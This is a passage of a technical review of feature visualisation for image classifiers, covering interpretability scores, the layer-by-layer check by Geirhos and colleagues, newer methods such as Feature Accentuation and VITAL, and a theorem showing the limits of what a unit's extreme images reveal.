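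Across single units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that a perfect score could have reached. The maximum is below 1 because each human result averages at most 30 answers and is therefore uncertain. (For a unit that people get right 80% of the time, 30 answers give a standard error of seven percentage points.) The researchers then tested 236 people on the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, all of them new to the human experiments. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between score and accuracy.

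These results are for dataset examples. For synthetic images, the researchers report only a correlation of 0.95 between the computed and human averages for whole networks. Although higher than 0.80, this is much weaker evidence, because averaging over many units hides large errors on individual ones. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with an older similarity model, LPIPS, the correlation across networks was still 0.98 for dataset examples, but the correlation across units fell to about 0.5.

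Because the score is computed without human participants, the researchers could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing the same with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Inception V1 had the highest average score. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly -0.5.

In most types of layer, the average score also changed with depth. It started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that and dropped again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85. The human experiments had shown a significant rise with depth in only two of the nine networks, but they tested so few units per network that they could have missed a modest trend.

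The scores are not enough to conclude that early units are harder to understand. The analysis left out the first layer, and the earliest layers it included scored well. The correlation of 0.85 is between 30 averages, so it is weak evidence of how much individual units vary. Later layers also tend to be wider, and wider layers scored higher, which the researchers acknowledge could confuse the comparison. The photographs that activate a late unit often come from one class and look alike, which makes matching by overall similarity easier.

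A network can get a high score without having learned anything. The researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training and found that its score was above chance before training began, when the weights were random and many units depended on colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. The rise came mostly from later layers, while the early layers did not improve.

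### What is left for an early-layer unit

Class accuracy, transferability and recognition by CLIP are useless for a unit that detects thin lines, because there is no class to recognise. Plausibility and FID could compare the unit's images with dataset examples instead of photographs of a class, but a close match might be a bad sign, since the alternating pixels that activate the line detector most are rare in photographs. Image-quality scores can mislead in the same way. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on three layers, all three methods got their best scores on both measures at the lowest layer, but the images there may look good without showing the stripes that most activate the units.

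VITAL matches activity in the layers before the unit, so it has less activity to match for units in early layers and none for units in the first layer.

The response is still useful, and it is most informative for a first-layer unit, because the highest possible response is known. With pixels between 0 and 1, the line detector (-1, 2, -1) can reach 2. A slightly blurred line, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), produces only 0.5, so the blur reduces the response by three quarters. Deeper in the network, the photographs that activate a unit most strongly can serve as the standard, as they do in the AUC.

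Another test is whether the image activates its own unit more than the others in the layer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend images that are selective in this sense. Each response first needs to be scaled by the unit's usual responses to photographs, because otherwise a second line detector with weights ten times larger would always have the higher response. Even after scaling, a correct image may not be very selective in early layers, which contain many near-duplicate units. With the cos² response to stripes from the earlier example, vertical stripes produce a response of 1 in a unit that prefers them and 0.97 in a neighbour that prefers stripes 10° away.

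Neither check measures whether a person could interpret the image. The machine interpretability score might, but it compares whole pictures, while an early unit's response depends on small details such as the width of a stripe. Nor has anyone shown that the score tracks human accuracy on synthetic images for individual units. It would be more reliable to test whether people can predict the unit's response to query images that differ only in such details. That test would still not show whether the network processes the synthetic image in the same way as an ordinary photograph that produces the same response.

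## Do the images show how a network handles ordinary photographs?

A synthetic image and a photograph can produce the same response in a neuron in different ways. A neuron in a late layer might reach a response of 10 because three channels in the previous layer respond strongly, or because fifty respond slightly. If photographs activate the neuron in the first way and its synthetic image in the second, someone who studies the image learns about a combination that rarely occurs in ordinary use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proposed a check for this difference and applied it to Inception V1.

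### Comparing the activity layer by layer

The researchers used the method of Olah and colleagues to make images for output units, because an output unit's class settles which photographs the unit should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, the check works as follows:

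1. Run two images through the network and list the responses of all the neurons in the layer to each.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if both images put the neurons in the same order, from weakest response to strongest, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
3. Average the correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (S), pairs of photographs from different classes (D), and pairs of a photograph and a synthetic image for the same class (V).
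4. Rescale the result: `score = (V - D)/(S - D)`

The score is 1 if the synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of something else do. For example, if S were 0.30, D 0.20 and V 0.22, the score would be 0.2.

The score stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. In many early and middle layers, the activity for a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the activity for a pizza or an aeroplane as to the activity for a synthetic "cat". Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

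The rise in the last third of the layers partly results from how the images are made. The search changes the image until the class score is high, so the layers that feed directly into that score must end up in a state that favours the class. The low scores in earlier layers are therefore more informative.

A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images scored badly only because they were unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated S and D with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the original collection but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and NINCO has none of those classes. In both, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the synthetic images resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. An unfamiliar source or subject therefore doesn't by itself explain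 the low scores.

### What the check covers

All the images were made for output units, and the researchers measured their effects in early layers, so this result is not evidence that images made for early layers are unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good synthetic image may have different low-level features from a photograph. But they object that the score is still near 0 in middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to patterns and parts of objects.

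Low scores in early layers are also hard to interpret because the check compares individual neurons, so the position of a pattern matters. Suppose a channel responds to one photograph with 5, 3, 1 and 0 at four positions, and to another with 0, 5, 3 and 1 because the same pattern is one position further along. The rank correlation is -0.2, although the channel detected the same pattern in both. Two photographs of cats may therefore produce hardly more similar responses in an early layer than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. S is then barely larger than D, so small changes in V change the score a lot. If the gap is 0.02, an increase of 0.01 in V raises the score by 0.5. The researchers left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01.

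The same check could be adapted to hidden units by comparing how the layers before a unit respond to its synthetic image and to the photographs that activate the unit most. This would leave little to measure for early units, because a second-layer unit has only one layer before it and a first-layer unit has none.

A good score would not prove that an image is faithful either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass but its synthetic image shows a realistic cow in a field, the image will pass. Dataset examples have the same weakness, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

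There is strong evidence that the middle layers do not treat class images made with the most widely used method like photographs of the class. The researchers go further and conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is too broad for a test of one method on ten classes in one network, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

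### Newer methods and the same check

Replies to the 2023 criticism came quickly. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) presented a stricter method and reported that its images cause activity inside a network similar to that caused by photographs. They later entered a competition in which people used such images to look for triggers planted in a network. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), they first had to change what the method maximised, because maximising the class score had tended to hide subtle features, such as the planted triggers, behind the stronger features of the class. An image can therefore cause activity similar to a photograph's and still leave out something that affects the network's output.

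*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. It changes the photograph x₀ to maximise

`a(x) - λ·‖h(x) - h(x₀)‖`

where h(x) is the activity in an early layer and λ sets how strongly the search must preserve that activity. At each step, the computer applies the same random crops to x and x₀.

The study then ran a version of the check. Ordinary feature-visualisation images did badly again, but the altered photographs resembled photographs of the class even more than photographs of the class resembled each other. When the penalty's strength, λ, was large, the early layers scored very well but the later ones did worse. When λ was 0, the images became more like those from ordinary feature visualisation.

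An image can score better than real photographs if it leaves out what is peculiar to each photograph. Suppose that half the variation in each photograph's activity is common to the class and the other half is specific to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image with only the common part has a correlation of about 0.71 with each photograph. Starting from a photograph also makes the check much easier to pass, since an unaltered photograph of the class would score about 1 without explaining anything.

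The study itself warns that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. It shows a photograph of an iguana altered to raise the scores of the classes that the photograph suppresses most. Features of a school bus appeared, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. To prevent this, the method's last step hides the changes wherever the original photograph did little to activate the unit.

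A small experiment tested whether the altered photographs help people predict a unit's response to photographs unlike those that activate it most. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with altered photographs, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The study reports a significant advantage for the altered photographs (p = 0.021), but each figure has a standard error of about five points, which is hard to reconcile with that significance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that altered photographs work better than dataset examples.

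VITAL, the 2025 method that matches the internal statistics of photographs, should do well on the check, but Görgün and colleagues do not report that result. They did examine activity in a network's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Images made with the older Fourier method all fell at one point away from any photograph, while VITAL's fell near the centre of the right cluster. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, but the dogs in them were hard to see, so natural activity in one late layer does not guarantee an image that people can read.

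VITAL's success there doesn't show how well it would work in earlier layers. Because it doesn't account for where in the image a response occurs, it would count the two photographs with the shifted pattern as a perfect match, even though their correlation in the check is -0.2.

In recent work too, a strong response is a poor guide to how a model processes natural images. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the optimised image raised the predicted response of the brain's face area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The study does not include the layer-by-layer check, and it cautions that the strong response does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

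### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Even an image that passed the check would show only one point in a unit's behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could work out from such points if the search were perfect. They considered a reader who has the images with the highest and lowest possible responses, knows both response values, and must predict the unit's response to any other image.

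One option is to ignore the images and always guess the midpoint between the two responses. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error.

A network that takes a single grey pixel x, between 0 (black) and 1 (white), is enough to show why. Consider two units:

`f(x) = max(0, 2x - 1)` and `g(x) = 1 - max(0, 1 - 2x)`

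Both units have their lowest response, 0, to black and their highest, 1, to white, so the reader receives the same images and numbers for both. But f stays at 0 until mid-grey (x = 0.5) and then rises, while g rises to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. Any prediction for mid-grey is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units. The reader can't even tell whether the response is closer to the highest or the lowest.

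(Black is only one of several lowest points for f, and white only one of several highest points for g. Giving the flat parts a very slight slope would make the extremes unique and barely change the result.)

The proof extends this to more pixels and to other highest and lowest points. For almost any unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes but very different responses in between. Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little:

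| What the reader knows about the unit | Can the reader predict any response as accurately as required? | Can the reader tell whether a response is closer to the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| Its response never changes faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| Brighter pixels never lower its response, or never raise it | No | No |
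| Its response is a weighted sum of several pixels, plus a constant | No | No |
| Its response is a weighted sum of one pixel, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| Its response is always the same | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the reader has no guarantee, though some predictions may still be right. Knowing a limit on how fast the response can change helps by ruling out alternatives. For example, a limit of 1 would rule out the units f and g, which both rise at a rate of 2. The response could then only go from 0 at black to 1 at white in a straight line, so the reader would know every response.

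### Why a weighted sum can fail

A weighted sum is the simplest kind of unit in an image classifier, so its failure is the most surprising row in the table. Two pixels are enough to produce it:

`f(x) = 0.9x₁ - 0.1x₂ + 0.1` and `g(x) = 0.1x₁ - 0.9x₂ + 0.9`

With pixels between 0 and 1, units f and g both have their highest response, 1, when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are swapped. But f depends mainly on the first pixel and g on the second, so when both pixels are white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The images that produce the highest and lowest responses show only the signs of the weights, as in the first-layer calculation with bounded pixels.

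The problem affects more units than the proof allows for. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both respond least to an all-black image and most to an all-white one, so a reader cannot use those images to tell them apart either. Yet the proof treats a weighted sum as fully recoverable if its lowest response is to an all-black image.

Fixing the image's length at 1, instead of bounding its pixels, solves the problem. The line detector's best image was then (-0.41, 0.82, -0.41). Multiplying that image by the detector's response to it, 2.45, gives the weights (-1, 2, -1), apart from rounding. A single image can therefore reveal everything about a first-layer unit, as long as the reader knows that the unit is in the first layer and how the image was limited.

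Geirhos and colleagues add that a penalty might recover the lost information even with bounded pixels. For example, the penalty could be half the sum of the squared pixel values, applied in both the search for a high response and the search for a low one. The two searches then return (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1) for f, and (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.9) for g, so the greys now show the sizes of the weights. The penalty makes the pair of images more informative here, although constraints often make an image less faithful.

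### How much does a worst-case result matter?

People do better than chance when they predict the responses of units in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their argument, because a reader's expectations may happen to suit the units that training produces. But another possible unit with the same extremes would mislead the same reader, and they know of no way to tell in advance which kind of unit one is looking at. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but how often it does so is an open question.

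The theorem also uses a reader's largest error on any possible image as its standard, which is severe. A reader who assumes that the output of the one-pixel units follows a straight line between black and white is wrong by 0.5 at mid-grey for both f and g, so the worst error is no better than with the midpoint guess. But the average error over all shades of grey is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for the midpoint guess. The images can therefore be useful on average without guaranteeing a smaller worst error.

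Experiments have to settle whether the images are useful for real units. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy dropped with slightly less extreme photographs, which is roughly what one would expect if the extremes reveal little about the responses in between.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether people find simpler units easier to predict. For each of 84 units in Inception V1, they started a search from each of the 20 photographs that activated the unit most. If a unit behaves almost like a weighted sum, the gradient should keep pointing in nearly the same direction during the search. People did predict units more accurately when the gradient turned less in the first few steps (the rank correlation between turning and accuracy was -0.36). But this relationship weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight path, had almost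 no correlation with accuracy (0.02). The researchers rightly call these results preliminary.

### Exploring with the images

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm what a unit does. They advise combining the images with dataset examples and other methods, and running their check on any new visualisation method. A model's developer can make both the images and the dataset examples misleading, so the researchers also advise outside auditors against relying on them.

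The advice to explore matches Crook's. It follows more directly from the theorem than from the check, because an image can suggest what to test even though researchers can't infer most of the unit's responses from it.

Adding dataset examples is sensible partly because synthetic images and photographs may help with different units. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units people could predict well from synthetic images were generally not the ones they could predict well from photographs, although performance with the two kinds of image was moderately correlated in a few networks. But the theorem's reasoning also applies to dataset examples. Two units can respond equally to the same nine photographs and differently to a tenth, so an explanation based on both kinds of image is still a hypothesis to test.
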